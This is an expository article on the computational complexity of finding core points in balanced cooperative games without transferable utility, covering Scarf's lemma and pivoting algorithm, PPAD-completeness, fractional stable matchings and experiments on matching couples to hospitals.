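# The computational complexity of finding core points in balanced games without transferable utility

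## The core of a game without side payments, and what it means to compute it

Cooperative game theory studies people or organisations that can make binding agreements with one another. Its basic model, the coalitional game, has a set of players and a description of what each group of them (a coalition) could secure for its members by acting alone. An outcome is in the core if no coalition could make every one of its members better off by acting alone. The core is a standard test of whether cooperation among all the players can last. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (Martínez Mori and Toriello, 2025) uses it to work out which bus services a city can run without giving some riders a reason to set up their own.

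Some games have an empty core, but in 1967 the economist Herbert Scarf proved that balanced games, a large class, always have a core point. His proof includes a procedure for finding one, which can take exponentially many steps. Kintali, Poplawski and colleagues (2009), in *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems*, proved that finding a core point in a balanced game is PPAD-complete. The problem is therefore as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

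### Coalitions and what they can attain

Early work on coalitional games assumed transferable utility, meaning that all players value some divisible good, usually money, in the same linear way. A single number v(S) is then enough to describe a coalition S. It is the total that S can earn, which the members may split as they like through side payments. Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg dropped this assumption in 1960. In a game without transferable utility (an NTU game), a player who does well out of an arrangement cannot compensate one who does badly, so a single total is no longer enough to describe what a coalition can achieve. A set V(S) of utility vectors replaces v(S). Each vector has one entry per member of S, and it belongs to V(S) if the members can reach those utilities by their own joint action.

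*Stable allocations in discrete exchange economies* (2022) gives the usual technical conditions on V(S). The set must be closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary. It must also be downward closed, meaning that a coalition that can attain a vector can attain any vector with smaller entries, because players can throw utility away. The vectors in V(S) that give every member at least what they could get alone must form a non-empty and bounded set.

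A coalition S blocks an outcome u if V(S) contains a vector that gives every member of S strictly more than u does. A core point is an outcome that the coalition of all players, N, can attain and that no coalition blocks. The core is therefore V(N) minus the interiors of all the sets V(S).

With transferable utility, each coalition S contributes one linear inequality, which requires its members' payoffs to add up to at least v(S). A linear program can handle any list of such inequalities, and fast algorithms for linear programs exist. Without transferable utility, S fails to block as long as at least one member would not gain. Each coalition then contributes an either-or condition ("A is content or B is content"), which a linear program cannot express. Martínez Mori and Toriello show that the core of their NTU games is a finite union of polytopes (flat-sided solids), and they need a separate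 set of alternatives for each coalition to describe it.

### Three players who want to pair off

Take three players, A, B and C, any two of whom may form a pair. A prefers AB to CA, B prefers BC to AB, and C prefers CA to BC. Everyone likes being alone least. Aharoni and Fleiner (2001), in *On a lemma of Scarf*, use this triangle of preferences to show why stable pairings can fail to exist. Give each player utility 2 in the favourite pair, 1 in the other pair and 0 alone:

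| Coalition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 2 | 1 | – |
| BC | – | 2 | 1 |
| CA | 1 | – | 2 |
| Each player alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that the three players together can only split up into groups. If A and B pair off, the outcome is (2, 1, 0), in the order A, B, C. B and C then block it, since B rises from 1 to 2 and C from 0 to 1. If B and C pair off, C and A block. If C and A pair off, A and B block, and if all three stay alone, any pair blocks. Every outcome is blocked, so the core is empty.

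### Balanced collections and balanced games

A collection of coalitions is balanced if each coalition S in it can be given a non-negative weight δ(S) so that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player sum to 1. The weight δ(S) can be read as the extent to which S forms. Any division of the players into separate groups is balanced, with every weight equal to 1. The three pairs AB, BC and CA also form a balanced collection, with weight 1/2 each, because every player belongs to two of them.

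An NTU game is balanced if, for every balanced collection, N can attain any vector that each coalition in the collection can attain for its own members. In the triangle, each pair can give both its members at least 1, so it can attain its part of (1, 1, 1). If the players can only split into groups, they cannot all get 1, so the game is unbalanced. The game becomes balanced once V(N) includes (1, 1, 1).

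No coalition blocks (1, 1, 1). The pair AB would raise A to 2 but leave B at 1, so B has no reason to move. Likewise, C gains nothing in BC, and A gains nothing in CA. The outcome is therefore a core point, and it is the only one in this game. To see that it is unique, suppose that C puts any weight on being alone. C's utility is then 0, so B must already have 2, or else B and C would block. But B has 2 only when all of B's weight is on BC, which leaves C no weight to put on being alone. By symmetry, no player puts weight on being alone, so each pair has weight 1/2 and no player gets more than 1. If A had less than 1, C and A would block, and the same argument applies to the other two players.

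This arrangement is stable only because B is indifferent. Under a stricter notion of stability, a coalition blocks if at least one member gains and none loses, so A and B would block (1, 1, 1). *Stable allocations in discrete exchange economies* therefore uses the term "weak core" for what most authors call the "core".

"Balanced" has a different meaning in games with transferable utility, and the blog post *Balanced set systems* (2009) warns against confusing the two. A game with transferable utility is balanced if, for every balanced collection with weights δ(S), the sum of δ(S)·v(S) is at most v(N). Suppose each pair in the triangle could earn 3 in money and split it freely. The weighted sum is 1/2 × (3 + 3 + 3) = 4.5, so balance requires that the three players together can earn at least 4.5. If they can earn exactly 4.5, paying each player 1.5 is a core outcome.

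Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967 showed that, for transferable utility, balance is necessary and sufficient for a non-empty core. Scarf's theorem for NTU games shows only that balance is sufficient. *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) points out that an unbalanced game may still have a core point. In the triangle example, suppose the three players together could reach (0, 2, 2) but not (1, 1, 1). The game is then unbalanced, yet no coalition blocks (0, 2, 2), because B and C already have the most that any pair could give them and A alone gets 0.

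### Floors, averages and time shares

Each player's entry in (1, 1, 1) is the lowest payoff that player gets in any of its coalitions. AB is worth 2 to A and CA is worth 1, so A's entry is 1. The definition of balance covers only vectors that every coalition in the collection can attain, so A's average of 1.5 plays no role in it.

Matching theory uses a slightly different form of the same idea. The players are the vertices of a hypergraph, a generalised graph whose hyperedges may join any number of vertices, and the hyperedges are the coalitions that are allowed to form. Each player ranks the hyperedges that contain them. A fractional matching gives every hyperedge a non-negative weight so that the weights at each player sum to at most 1. It is stable if every hyperedge e has at least one member for whom the weights on the hyperedges they like at least as much as e sum to 1. The matching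 then puts no weight on any hyperedge that this member likes less than e, so the member has no reason to help e form.

The triangle passes this test with weight 1/2 on each pair. For the pair AB, the relevant member is B, whose pairs AB and BC have total weight 1 and are both at least as good for B as AB. Aharoni and Fleiner used Scarf's lemma, the combinatorial theorem behind Scarf's proof about the core, to prove that every such system of preferences has a fractional stable matching, however large the hyperedges. When each coalition has a single utility vector and the utilities follow the players' rankings, the weights that support a core point form a fractional stable matching, and the players' floors in a fractional stable matching form a core point.

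Chen, Roy and Sorge (2021), in *Fractional Matchings under Preferences*, interpret the weights as shares of time, as when a freelancer divides the working week among several companies or a nurse works some shifts with one colleague and some with another. For pairs, they distinguish ordinal stability, which is the condition just given, from cardinal stability, under which a pair blocks only if both members would get more from a full-time partnership than they get on average now. Suppose a player spends half her time with a partner worth 3 to her and half with a partner worth 1, for an average of 2. Under the cardinal definition, she would not join a block for a full-time offer worth exactly 2, because it doesn't improve her average. Under the ordinal definition she would, because she spends half her time with a partner worth less than the offer. Chen and colleagues show that every ordinally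 stable fractional matching is also cardinally stable and that the converse fails. The core of an NTU game corresponds to ordinal stability, the more demanding notion.

In the triangle, if the members of a pair have to be in the same place, only one pair can meet at a time. Three half-days of meetings then take a day and a half, with each player busy for one day and idle for half a day. The weight 1/2 is a share of each player's own working time, and the three shares do not fit into one common day. This problem does not arise when the players fall into two sides, such as workers and firms, and every pair takes one member from each side. By a classical theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, on which Chen and colleagues rely, any fractional matching of this kind is a mixture of ordinary matchings, which the players can carry out in turn. Whether N can attain what a balanced collection supports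 therefore depends on the application.

### The input is a list of coalitions

We must specify the input before asking how hard it is to find a core point. Kintali and colleagues do so by defining a problem they call CORE-BALANCED-NTU.

- The input names the set N of players and a collection of coalitions, none of which is N itself.
- For each coalition S in the collection, the input lists a finite number of utility vectors with one entry per member of S. The coalition can attain any vector that is, entry by entry, no larger than one of these.
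- A coalition that is missing from the list can attain only 0 for each of its members.
- V(N) is the set of all vectors u for which there is some balanced collection whose coalitions can all attain their parts of u.
- The task is to output a core point.

The input for the triangle consists of three coalitions with one vector each. It does not need to include (1, 1, 1), which belongs to V(N) because the three pairs support it.

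This definition of V(N) makes every input a balanced game, so there is no need to check for balancedness, and Scarf's theorem guarantees a core point for any list. But it also assumes that the players together can do everything a balanced collection supports. An application in which the whole group faces tighter limits, like the three players who could only split into groups, falls outside the problem and may have no core point.

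A proposed answer u is easy to check. It lies in V(N) exactly when the coalitions that can attain their parts of u can be given non-negative weights such that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player sum to 1. A linear program can test this. A coalition on the list blocks u if one of its listed vectors beats u in every entry, so one pass through the list tests for blocking. Coalitions missing from the list can matter only where u leaves players below 0. N needs no separate test, because it can improve on u for every player only if some coalition in the supporting collection can do so for its own members.

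To find the answer, one can limit the search to vectors in which each player's entry is either 0 or a number that the list contains for that player, since a floor is always such a number. This leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 candidates in the triangle. With a hundred players and three possible levels each, it leaves 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, which is too many to check one by one.

The length of the list matters because computer scientists measure running time against the length of the input. A set of n players has 2^n − 1 non-empty coalitions. That is 1,023 for ten players, more than a billion for thirty and about 1.3 × 10^30 for a hundred. If the list covers all of them, an algorithm may be fast relative to its input but useless in practice, because with many players nobody could write the input down. Martínez Mori and Toriello describe the format as exponential in size.

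That description is fair when most coalitions can achieve something on their own, but the format also allows short lists. In the games that Kintali and colleagues construct for their hardness proof, the list grows only in proportion to the number of players, so the difficulty cannot come from the length of the input.

Describing a game more compactly can make proposed answers hard to check. In the games of Martínez Mori and Toriello, every player owns a bundle of resources and puts a value on each of several public goods, and a coalition pools its resources to produce whatever they allow. A few tables of numbers describe the whole game, however many coalitions there are. If no player dislikes any of the goods, the game is also balanced, so it has a core point. But checking whether a given outcome is in the core of such a game is co-NP-complete. A blocking coalition, once found, quickly proves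 that an outcome is not in the core, but no efficient test can confirm that an outcome is in the core unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Checking is this hard even when there is only one resource, each player owns one unit of it and the outcome gives everybody utility 1. A list of coalitions is unwieldy for large groups, but it keeps proposed answers easy to check, as the theory of PPAD requires.

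### Search problems with a guaranteed answer

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as the square or the cube. Mathematicians usually treat such an algorithm as fast. A search problem here is a task whose solutions are short and can be verified in polynomial time. Csáji (2026), in *Finding Integral Stable Matchings is PPAD-Complete*, writes FP for the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. A search problem is total if every input has at least one solution, and CORE-BALANCED-NTU is total by Scarf's theorem.

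NP-completeness, the most familiar tool for showing that a problem is hard, applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given game has a core point. For balanced games the answer is always yes, so NP-completeness can't be used to show that finding a core point is hard. Complexity theorists instead compare total problems such as this one using reductions. A reduction from problem X to problem Y consists of two fast translations. One turns any input of X into an input of Y, and the other turns any solution of that Y-input back into a solution of the original X-input. A fast algorithm for Y then gives a fast algorithm for X, so Y is at least as hard as X.

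The standard benchmark for problems of this kind is END OF THE LINE. It concerns a directed graph in which each node has at most one incoming arrow and at most one outgoing arrow. Such a graph consists of separate paths, closed loops and isolated nodes. The input gives a node with an outgoing arrow but no incoming one, which is therefore the start of a path. The path cannot run back into itself, because some node would then have one incoming arrow too many, and the graph is finite, so the path must end. The task is to find that end, or any node other than the given one where a path starts or ends.

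This is trivial on a graph small enough to draw. It becomes difficult because the input describes the graph with a circuit, in effect a short program, instead of a list of nodes and arrows. The circuit takes the name of a node and returns the next node and the previous one. If names are strings of 100 bits, the graph can have 2^100 nodes, around 1.3 × 10^30, while the circuit stays small. Following the path from the given start always leads to an answer eventually, but a computer that took a billion steps a second might need forty trillion years. Any faster method would have to get information about the far end of the path from the circuit itself.

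Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD in 1991. The name stands for "polynomial parity argument in a directed graph", and the class contains every total search problem that reduces to END OF THE LINE. A problem in PPAD has a solution for the same reason that a path with a start must have an end. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, because each of them reduces to it. It is PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD.

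Finding a core point of a balanced game is a natural candidate for the class because Scarf's procedure reaches one by following a path. Shapley's later proof in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (1972), which adapts a lemma about coloured triangulations, also follows a path. The completeness result of Kintali and colleagues shows that any method for finding the end of a line can find core points, and that any fast method for finding core points for every list of coalitions would also give a fast method for finding the end of every line. The second implication concerns the worst inputs, so many games can still be easy, as the triangle is.

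A fast method of that kind would also compute Nash equilibria, the stable strategy choices that John Nash proved to exist in every finite game. Finding one in a two-player game is PPAD-complete too. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) observe in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that researchers have proposed many algorithms for the task since Nash's 1951 proof, but that none is known to run in polynomial time.

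## Scarf's lemma and its pivoting algorithm

Scarf proved his theorem about the core with a lemma about two matrices whose rows and columns represent the same things. In a game, each row represents a player and each column an option open to a coalition. One matrix records who takes part in each option, and the other records what the option is worth to each player. The lemma guarantees that some small set of columns satisfies two conditions at once, one on each matrix. Scarf's algorithm finds such a set by exchanging one column at a time, and the set yields a core point.

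### The two conditions

Let B and C be matrices with m rows and n columns, where n is greater than m, and let b be a vector of m positive numbers. Call B the constraint matrix and C the ranking matrix, to keep them apart from the players B and C of the triangle. In the form that Aharoni and Fleiner use, the lemma has three assumptions:

- The first m columns of the constraint matrix form an identity matrix, so column i has a 1 in row i and zeros elsewhere.
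- The vectors x with non-negative entries and Bx = b form a bounded set. If B has no negative entries, this only requires every column to contain a positive entry.
- In row i of the ranking matrix, column i has the smallest entry, and the rest of the first m columns have larger entries than any later column.

Under these assumptions there is a set J of m columns with both of the following properties:

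- J is a feasible basis. Its columns in the constraint matrix are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), and Bx = b has a solution with non-negative weights on the columns in J and weight 0 on all other columns.
- J is a subordinating set. For every column k of the ranking matrix, there is a row in which k's entry is no larger than the entry of any column in J.

The floor of a row is its smallest entry among the columns in J. J is subordinating exactly when no column is above the floor in every row. Recent papers often call a subordinating set an "ordinal basis" and a set with both properties a "dominating basis".

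Each property is easy to achieve alone. The first m columns are a feasible basis, with weights equal to b. They are not a subordinating set, because their floors are the smallest entries in each row and every later column lies above all of them. Replacing column 1 with the later column that has the largest entry in row 1 gives a subordinating set, because no later column then exceeds the floor of row 1, and each of the first m columns still has the smallest entry in its own row. The algorithm starts from these two sets, which differ in a single column.

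### From a list of coalitions to the matrices, and back to a core point

Suppose a game is given as a list of coalitions, each with finitely many utility vectors. The first m columns represent the individual players, and each later column represents one listed vector. For a vector w that coalition S can reach, the column in the constraint matrix has a 1 for each member of S and a 0 for everyone else. In the ranking matrix, the same column has the utility w_i in the row of each member i and a very large number in the rows of all non-members. A player's own column has 0 in that player's row and still larger numbers elsewhere. Every entry of b is 1. The construction drops vectors that give some member 0 or less, since they can never block an outcome in which everyone has at least 0, and it orders equal entries in a row arbitrarily.

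The floors of J form a core point u. Since Bx = b, the weights on the columns that contain a given player sum to 1, so the coalitions with positive weight form a balanced collection. Each of these coalitions can give every member i at least u_i, because u_i is the smallest entry in row i among the columns of J. The game is balanced, so all the players together can attain u.

Now suppose that some coalition S could block u. Then one of its listed vectors would give each member strictly more than the floor. That vector's column has very large numbers in the non-members' rows, and these also lie above the floor. The whole column would then lie above the floor, so J would not be subordinating. The large numbers make the test depend only on the members of S, who alone decide whether S forms.

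Aharoni and Fleiner use the same design for preference systems, with ranks in place of utilities. For any hyperedge e, some player v has a row in which e's entry is no larger than that of any column in J. The column for v alone has the smallest entry in that row, so it cannot belong to J, and v's weight of 1 must lie entirely on hyperedges that contain v. The hyperedge e must also contain v, because otherwise its entry would be larger than theirs. So every hyperedge e has a member v whose full weight is on hyperedges that v likes at least as much as e. This is the definition of a fractional stable matching.

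### The feasible pivot and the ordinal pivot

The algorithm keeps a feasible basis F and a subordinating set O that share all but one of their columns. It changes F and O alternately until they are equal.

A feasible pivot brings a chosen column t into F and removes another. Since the columns of F are linearly independent, column t of the constraint matrix is a combination of them in exactly one way, with coefficients y_j. Giving t a weight of θ changes the weight on each column j of F from x_j to x_j − θy_j. The algorithm raises θ to the smallest ratio x_j/y_j among the columns with positive y_j, where the first of these weights reaches 0, and removes that column. At least one y_j must be positive, or else θ could grow without limit and the set of solutions would be unbounded. The simplex method for linear programs uses the same step, which requires solving m linear equations in m unknowns.

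An ordinal pivot instead starts from the column that must leave O and finds the one that must enter. It relies on the fact that each column of a subordinating set provides the floor in exactly one row. A column of O that provided no floor would lie above the floor in every row, contradicting the definition. Since O has as many columns as there are rows, each column provides exactly one floor.

Suppose that the departing column provided the floor in row p. Once it leaves, the smallest entry in that row belongs to another column of O, which already provided the floor in some row q and now provides both. The entering column must take over one of these two rows. Taking over row p would only bring back the departed column, so it must take over row q. To do so, it must lie above the current floors in all the other rows and, among the columns that do, have the largest entry in row q. If the algorithm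 chose any other such column, the one with the largest entry would lie above every floor.

An ordinal pivot requires only a search through the ranking matrix, with no arithmetic. It raises the floor in row p, lowers it in row q and leaves the other floors unchanged. It is reversible, since removing the new column brings back the old one. The one exception is when the m − 1 remaining columns all stand for single players. These columns can be completed in only one way, and the algorithm meets this case only at its start.

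### The triangle, step by step

The triangle from the previous section has six columns: the three single players and the three pairs. The ranking matrix below follows the rules above, with larger numbers for better options and the largest for options that leave the player out. *Scarf's algorithm and stable marriages* (Faenza, He and Sethuraman, 2023) uses the same matrix to illustrate a subordinating set.

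| Row | A | B | C | AB | BC | CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The natural choice, b = (1, 1, 1), produces a tie at the first pivot. Replacing it with (1, 1 + e, 1 + 2e), for a tiny positive e, removes all the ties.

The feasible basis starts as {A, B, C}, with each player alone. Among the pairs, BC has the largest entry in row A, which is 3, so the subordinating set starts as {B, C, BC}.

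In the first round, BC enters the feasible basis. Each unit of weight on BC reduces the weights on the single-player coalitions B and C by one unit each. B's weight is 1 + e and C's is 1 + 2e, so B's reaches 0 first and its column leaves the basis. The ordinal pivot then removes B from the subordinating set as well. BC now has the smallest entry in row B, as it already did in row A. The entering column must have an entry above 2 in row B and above 0 in row C. Only A and CA meet both conditions, and CA enters because it has the larger entry in row A.

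In the second round, CA enters the feasible basis and reduces the weights of A alone and C alone. C's remaining weight is only e, so C leaves. C then also leaves the subordinating set, and BC provides the floors of rows B and C. Among the columns with entries above 1 in rows A and C, AB has the largest entry in row B, so it enters the subordinating set.

The third round brings AB into the feasible basis. The column for AB equals twice the column for A, plus the column for BC, minus the column for CA. Each unit of weight added to AB therefore lowers the weight on A by two and on BC by one, and raises the weight on CA by one. The weight on A reaches 0 first, so A leaves the basis, and the two sets are now the same.

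| After round | Feasible basis, with weights | Subordinating set | Floors of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A: 1, B: 1 + e, C: 1 + 2e | B, C, BC | 3, 0, 0 |
| 1 | A: 1, BC: 1 + e, C: e | C, BC, CA | 1, 2, 0 |
| 2 | A: 1 − e, BC: 1 + e, CA: e | AB, BC, CA | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | AB: (1 − e)/2, BC: (1 + 3e)/2, CA: (1 + e)/2 | AB, BC, CA | 1, 1, 1 |

Setting e to 0 gives each pair weight 1/2, and the floors are the core point (1, 1, 1). With e at 0, rounds 1 and 2 would have the same arrangement, with B and C together and A alone, so round 2 would change only the basis. Round 3 would move half of the weight at once.

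### Why the algorithm never returns to an earlier position

Until the algorithm stops, the feasible basis F always contains column 1, the subordinating set O does not, and O has one column t that F lacks. In the triangle, column 1 is the column for A.

The only moves from such a position to another are a feasible pivot that brings t into F and an ordinal pivot that drops t from O. Both moves are reversible, so each position has at most two neighbours. The algorithm arrives from one and moves to the other. The starting position has only one neighbour, because dropping t there would leave only single players, and the ordinal pivot has no second completion in that case.

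The algorithm never repeats a position. If it did, it would have to enter the first repeated position from a new neighbour. But it has already visited both neighbours of an ordinary position, and the only neighbour of the start. Since the number of positions is finite, the algorithm must stop. It stops only when column 1 leaves F or enters O, and at that moment F and O are equal.

The argument requires every feasible pivot to be unique. When two weights reach 0 together, either column can leave, and a careless series of choices can make the algorithm cycle. Perturbing b, as in the triangle, prevents this. If the perturbation is small enough, the final set is also a feasible basis for the original b. Alternatively, one can keep b unchanged and use a tie-breaking rule.

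When there are no ties, the number of solutions is odd, which is slightly stronger than existence. Every set J that satisfies the lemma has exactly one neighbouring position, so it is the end of a path. The only other end is the starting position. Each path has two ends, so the total number of ends is even, and leaving out the starting position gives an odd number of solutions. The next section gives these paths a direction, which membership in PPAD requires.

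*Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (Lyu and Li, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this kind, written in the proof language Lean. The proof, taken from the mathematician Nikolai Ivanov, describes the path as a walk through a building. Every internal door belongs to exactly two rooms, and a walk that enters through the one suitable outside door must end in a room of the desired type. Instead of using a constraint matrix, this version gives each column a single colour and requires the colours in the chosen set to match the rows that the set controls. It therefore corresponds to constraint matrices with a single 1 in each column, which is enough for the fixed-point theorems that Lyu and Li go on to prove, but not for coalitions with several members.

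### How many steps it takes

Each pivot takes little computation, so the running time depends on the number of pivots. The argument above bounds that number only by the number of possible positions. With 100 players and 300 coalitions, there are 400 columns and more than 10^96 ways to choose 100 of them.

One way to prove a better bound would be to find a quantity that improves at every step and cannot improve many times. The floors do not work in general, because each ordinal pivot raises one player's floor and lowers another's. In the triangle, one pivot lowers A's floor from 3 to 1 and raises B's from 0 to 2, and a later pivot lowers B's to 1 and raises C's from 0 to 1. Nobody has found a polynomial bound that holds for all inputs.

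The number of pivots has no polynomial bound for the algorithm as it stands. Faenza and colleagues cite 2010 work by Jack Edmonds, Stéphane Gaubert and Vladimir Gurvich with examples in which the path is unique and has exponentially many steps. These examples do not depend on any unproved assumption about complexity classes. Some of the literature uses a weaker argument. For example, in *Matching Couples with Scarf's Algorithm*, Biró, Fleiner and Irving (2016) infer from the problem's PPAD-hardness that the number of pivots can be exponential, which follows only if PPAD-complete problems have no fast algorithm.

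The exponential examples show only that this algorithm can be slow. Faenza and colleagues report that another method can solve the same inputs in polynomial time. Showing that every method is slow on some inputs requires the hardness proof.

### Two-sided matching: a bound on the number of rounds

In 2023, Faenza and colleagues proved that Scarf's algorithm is fast for the stable marriage problem, in which every pair consists of one man and one woman and each person ranks the members of the other side. This was the first such proof for an important class of problems. Fast algorithms for stable marriage had existed since David Gale and Lloyd Shapley's work of 1962, so the result is interesting for what it shows about Scarf's algorithm.

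Here b consists of ones and ties are common, so the proof needs a rule for choosing which column leaves the feasible basis. If we draw each pair in the basis as a line between two players and each single player in the basis as a loop, every connected part of the drawing is a tree with exactly one loop. A new pair either closes a cycle within one tree or joins two trees, which creates a path between two loops. The columns that can leave lie on this cycle or path.

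Where they can, Faenza and colleagues remove a column that provides some woman's floor, which raises her floor and lowers a man's. Otherwise they remove the loop of the man they call the separator. Under this rule, the algorithm in effect introduces the men one at a time, and the separator is the latest to join. While he is the separator, the algorithm rearranges the matching in the women's favour until it is stable among the women and the men introduced so far, and then the next man joins.

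In every round, either the sum of the women's floors rises or the next man becomes the separator. The sum never falls, and the separator never moves back to an earlier man. This gives a measure of progress that the general case lacks, and it limits the number of rounds to the order of n² for n people. The proof uses a specific ranking matrix, and it remains open whether every ranking matrix that satisfies the lemma's assumptions would work. Faenza and colleagues show that using a standard perturbation of b instead of the tie-breaking rule also leads to a polynomial number of rounds. This helps explain why earlier experiments with perturbed two-sided problems had run quickly.

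The same work finds a limit on which solutions the lemma can produce. If the ranking matrix follows the players' preferences in the way Aharoni and Fleiner prescribe, every set J gives at least one person their best partner in any stable matching. The lemma therefore cannot produce a stable matching that gives nobody their best stable partner, however ties are broken. Faenza and colleagues construct an infinite family of examples in which the number of stable matchings grows exponentially, but only two of them give anyone their best stable partner. The limit applies to any method that searches for J, so a faster algorithm would not remove it.

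### Coalitions that follow the branches of a tree

*Scarf's Algorithm on Arborescence Hypergraphs* (Chandrasekaran, Faenza and colleagues, 2024) extended the polynomial bound to some coalitions of more than two players. An arborescence is a tree whose links all point away from a single root. Each player corresponds to a link, and a coalition may form only if its members make up one directed path. The simplest case is a row of players in which only unbroken stretches may cooperate. Coalitions can be any size, players can have any preferences, and there is no limit on how many coalitions a player can join.

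In these games Scarf's algorithm can reach a stable matching in no more rounds than there are players, with a total running time proportional to the number of players times the number of coalitions. For 100 players in a row, where each of the 5,050 stretches of consecutive players is a possible coalition, 100 rounds are enough. The weights in the result are all 0 or 1, so each coalition either forms or does not.

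Three choices make this possible. The players' numbers increase towards the root. The columns are grouped by the highest-numbered member of each coalition, and each group is arranged in that member's order of preference. An artificial player who belongs to no coalition takes the role that A had in the triangle.

The last component is a tie-breaking rule, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues call "first forward arc leaving". Every feasible basis corresponds to a tree on the same points as the original tree, and this tree contains exactly one route between the two points that the entering coalition connects, followed from the coalition's start to its end. As the entering coalition's weight grows, weights fall on the links that the route follows forwards and rise on those it follows backwards. The rule removes the first forward link with weight 0 or, if there is none, the first forward link.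 With this rule, each round moves the algorithm to a higher-numbered group of columns, and there are no more groups than players.

A small example from the same paper shows the rule's effect. Link 4 starts at the root, link 3 follows it, and links 1 and 2 branch off from the end of link 3. The possible coalitions are {2, 3}, {1, 3}, {3, 4} and {1, 3, 4}, and players 2 and 3 both like {2, 3} best. The first feasible pivot brings in {2, 3}. Players 2 and 3 each have weight 1 on being alone, so either of their single columns could leave. The route for {2, 3} passes through link 3 first, so the rule removes the column for 3, and the algorithm finishes after one round with 2 and 3 together and the others alone. If the column for 2 leaves instead, the algorithm brings in {1, 3} with weight 0 and needs a second round to reach the same matching. This detour is trivial with four players, but a bound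 on the number of rounds has to exclude detours of this kind.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues can also apply their rule to network hypergraphs, whose trees may have links in both directions, but they have no polynomial bound for this larger family. A different polynomial algorithm already existed for arborescences.

### Experiments with couples and hospitals

The algorithm may still be useful in practice when no polynomial bound is available. Biró, Fleiner and Irving tested it on assigning junior doctors (residents) to hospitals when some doctors form couples who want posts near each other. A stable assignment may not exist in this setting, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

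The lemma applies to this problem with few changes. A couple's joint application becomes a column with three players, the two hospitals and the couple, who count as one. If both partners apply to the same hospital, the column has a 2 in that hospital's row, because the couple would fill two posts. The entry of b is 1 for each single doctor and each couple, and the number of posts for each hospital. Scarf's algorithm always finds a fractional solution, which is a stable assignment if all its weights are whole numbers.

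For each number of couples, Biró and colleagues compared Scarf's algorithm with two alternatives on 1,000 random inputs. Each input had 500 residents, 500 posts across 50 programmes, and preference lists of length six. The first alternative was the method that Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson designed for the American residency match. The second was a set of newer heuristics from an earlier study, and the table shows only the heuristic that did best for each number of couples.

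| Couples | Roth–Peranson method | Best newer heuristic | Scarf's algorithm, whole-number solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 952 | 976 | 895 |
| 50 | 701 | 911 | 649 |
| 100 | 395 | 811 | 426 |
| 150 | 170 | 682 | 316 |
| 200 | 41 | 281 | 202 |
| 225 | 9 | 71 | 174 |
| 250 | 3 | 10 | 158 |

Scarf's algorithm performed worst of the three methods when couples were rare. It overtook the Roth–Peranson method at 100 couples and the best newer heuristic at 225, when 90% of residents belonged to a couple. Nobody knows how many of the random inputs had a stable assignment, so a count of 158 could be close to the maximum or far below it.

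When the algorithm failed to find a whole-number solution, it still returned a fractional one. With 250 couples, 588 of the 1,000 solutions had only weights of 0, 1/2 or 1, and a weight of 1/2 might correspond to a half-time post. The fractional solutions averaged 3.9 fractional weights with 12 couples and 15.7 with 250.

The algorithm finished on all 11,000 inputs, which suggests that exponentially long paths are rare among random inputs of this size. But Biró and colleagues did not report the number of pivots, and did not compare running times because they had programmed the methods on different platforms. The results therefore show more about how often the answer is usable than about how the amount of computation grows with the number of players.

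They also used only one perturbation of b for each input, and the choice can affect the result. In one example with three couples, two single residents and eight hospitals with one post each, Biró and colleagues perturbed b with the reciprocals of large prime numbers. With one sequence of primes, the algorithm split a couple's application and a single resident's applications into halves, while with another it found the only stable assignment. Several runs with different perturbations might therefore solve more inputs than the table shows, but Biró and colleagues left that question open.

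## Why the problem lies in PPAD, and how hard PPAD is thought to be

Scarf's path always leads to a core point. For the problem to be in PPAD, there must also be a fast way to check a proposed answer, and a way to tell which direction along the path is forward using only the current position.

### Checking a proposed core point

Checking a proposed core point u takes one pass through the list of coalitions, to look for a blocking one, and one linear program, to test whether all the players together can attain u. The program that Kintali and colleagues use has a variable x_S for every coalition S that can give each of its members at least as much as u does. A player whose entry in u is 0 also gets a variable for being alone. The program looks for non-negative values such that, for every player i,

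sum of x_S over all coalitions S that contain i = 1.

Kintali and colleagues write this out for games with one vector per coalition. When coalitions have several vectors, S gets its variable if at least one of its vectors is large enough.

In the triangle, where each pair is worth 2 to one member and 1 to the other, the outcome (2, 2, 0) shows why the list alone is not enough. No coalition blocks it, because A and B already have the most that any pair could give them. But AB can give B only 1 and CA can give A only 1, so neither pair gets a variable and the equation for A becomes 0 = 1. The outcome (2, 1, 0) satisfies the equations, with weight 1 on AB and weight 1 on C alone, but B and C block it.

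TFNP is the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. It contains PPAD and several other classes, each defined by the type of argument that guarantees a solution exists.

### Turning the path into a line

Kintali (2008), in *Complexity of Scarf's Lemma and Related Problems*, gives the formal definition of END OF THE LINE, in which one circuit computes the next node and another computes the previous one. An arrow runs from v to w only if the first circuit maps v to w and the second maps w to v, so any two circuits define a legitimate graph.

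For Scarf's lemma, the nodes are the algorithm's positions and the sets J that solve the lemma. Each position pairs a feasible basis F with a subordinating set O. With 100 players and 300 coalitions there are 400 columns, so 800 bits can encode a node, with one bit per column for each of the two sets. Most 800-bit strings do not encode a position, and the circuits treat them as isolated nodes. A circuit recognises a valid position by solving a system of linear equations for F and searching the ranking matrix for O. One pivot then produces a neighbour.

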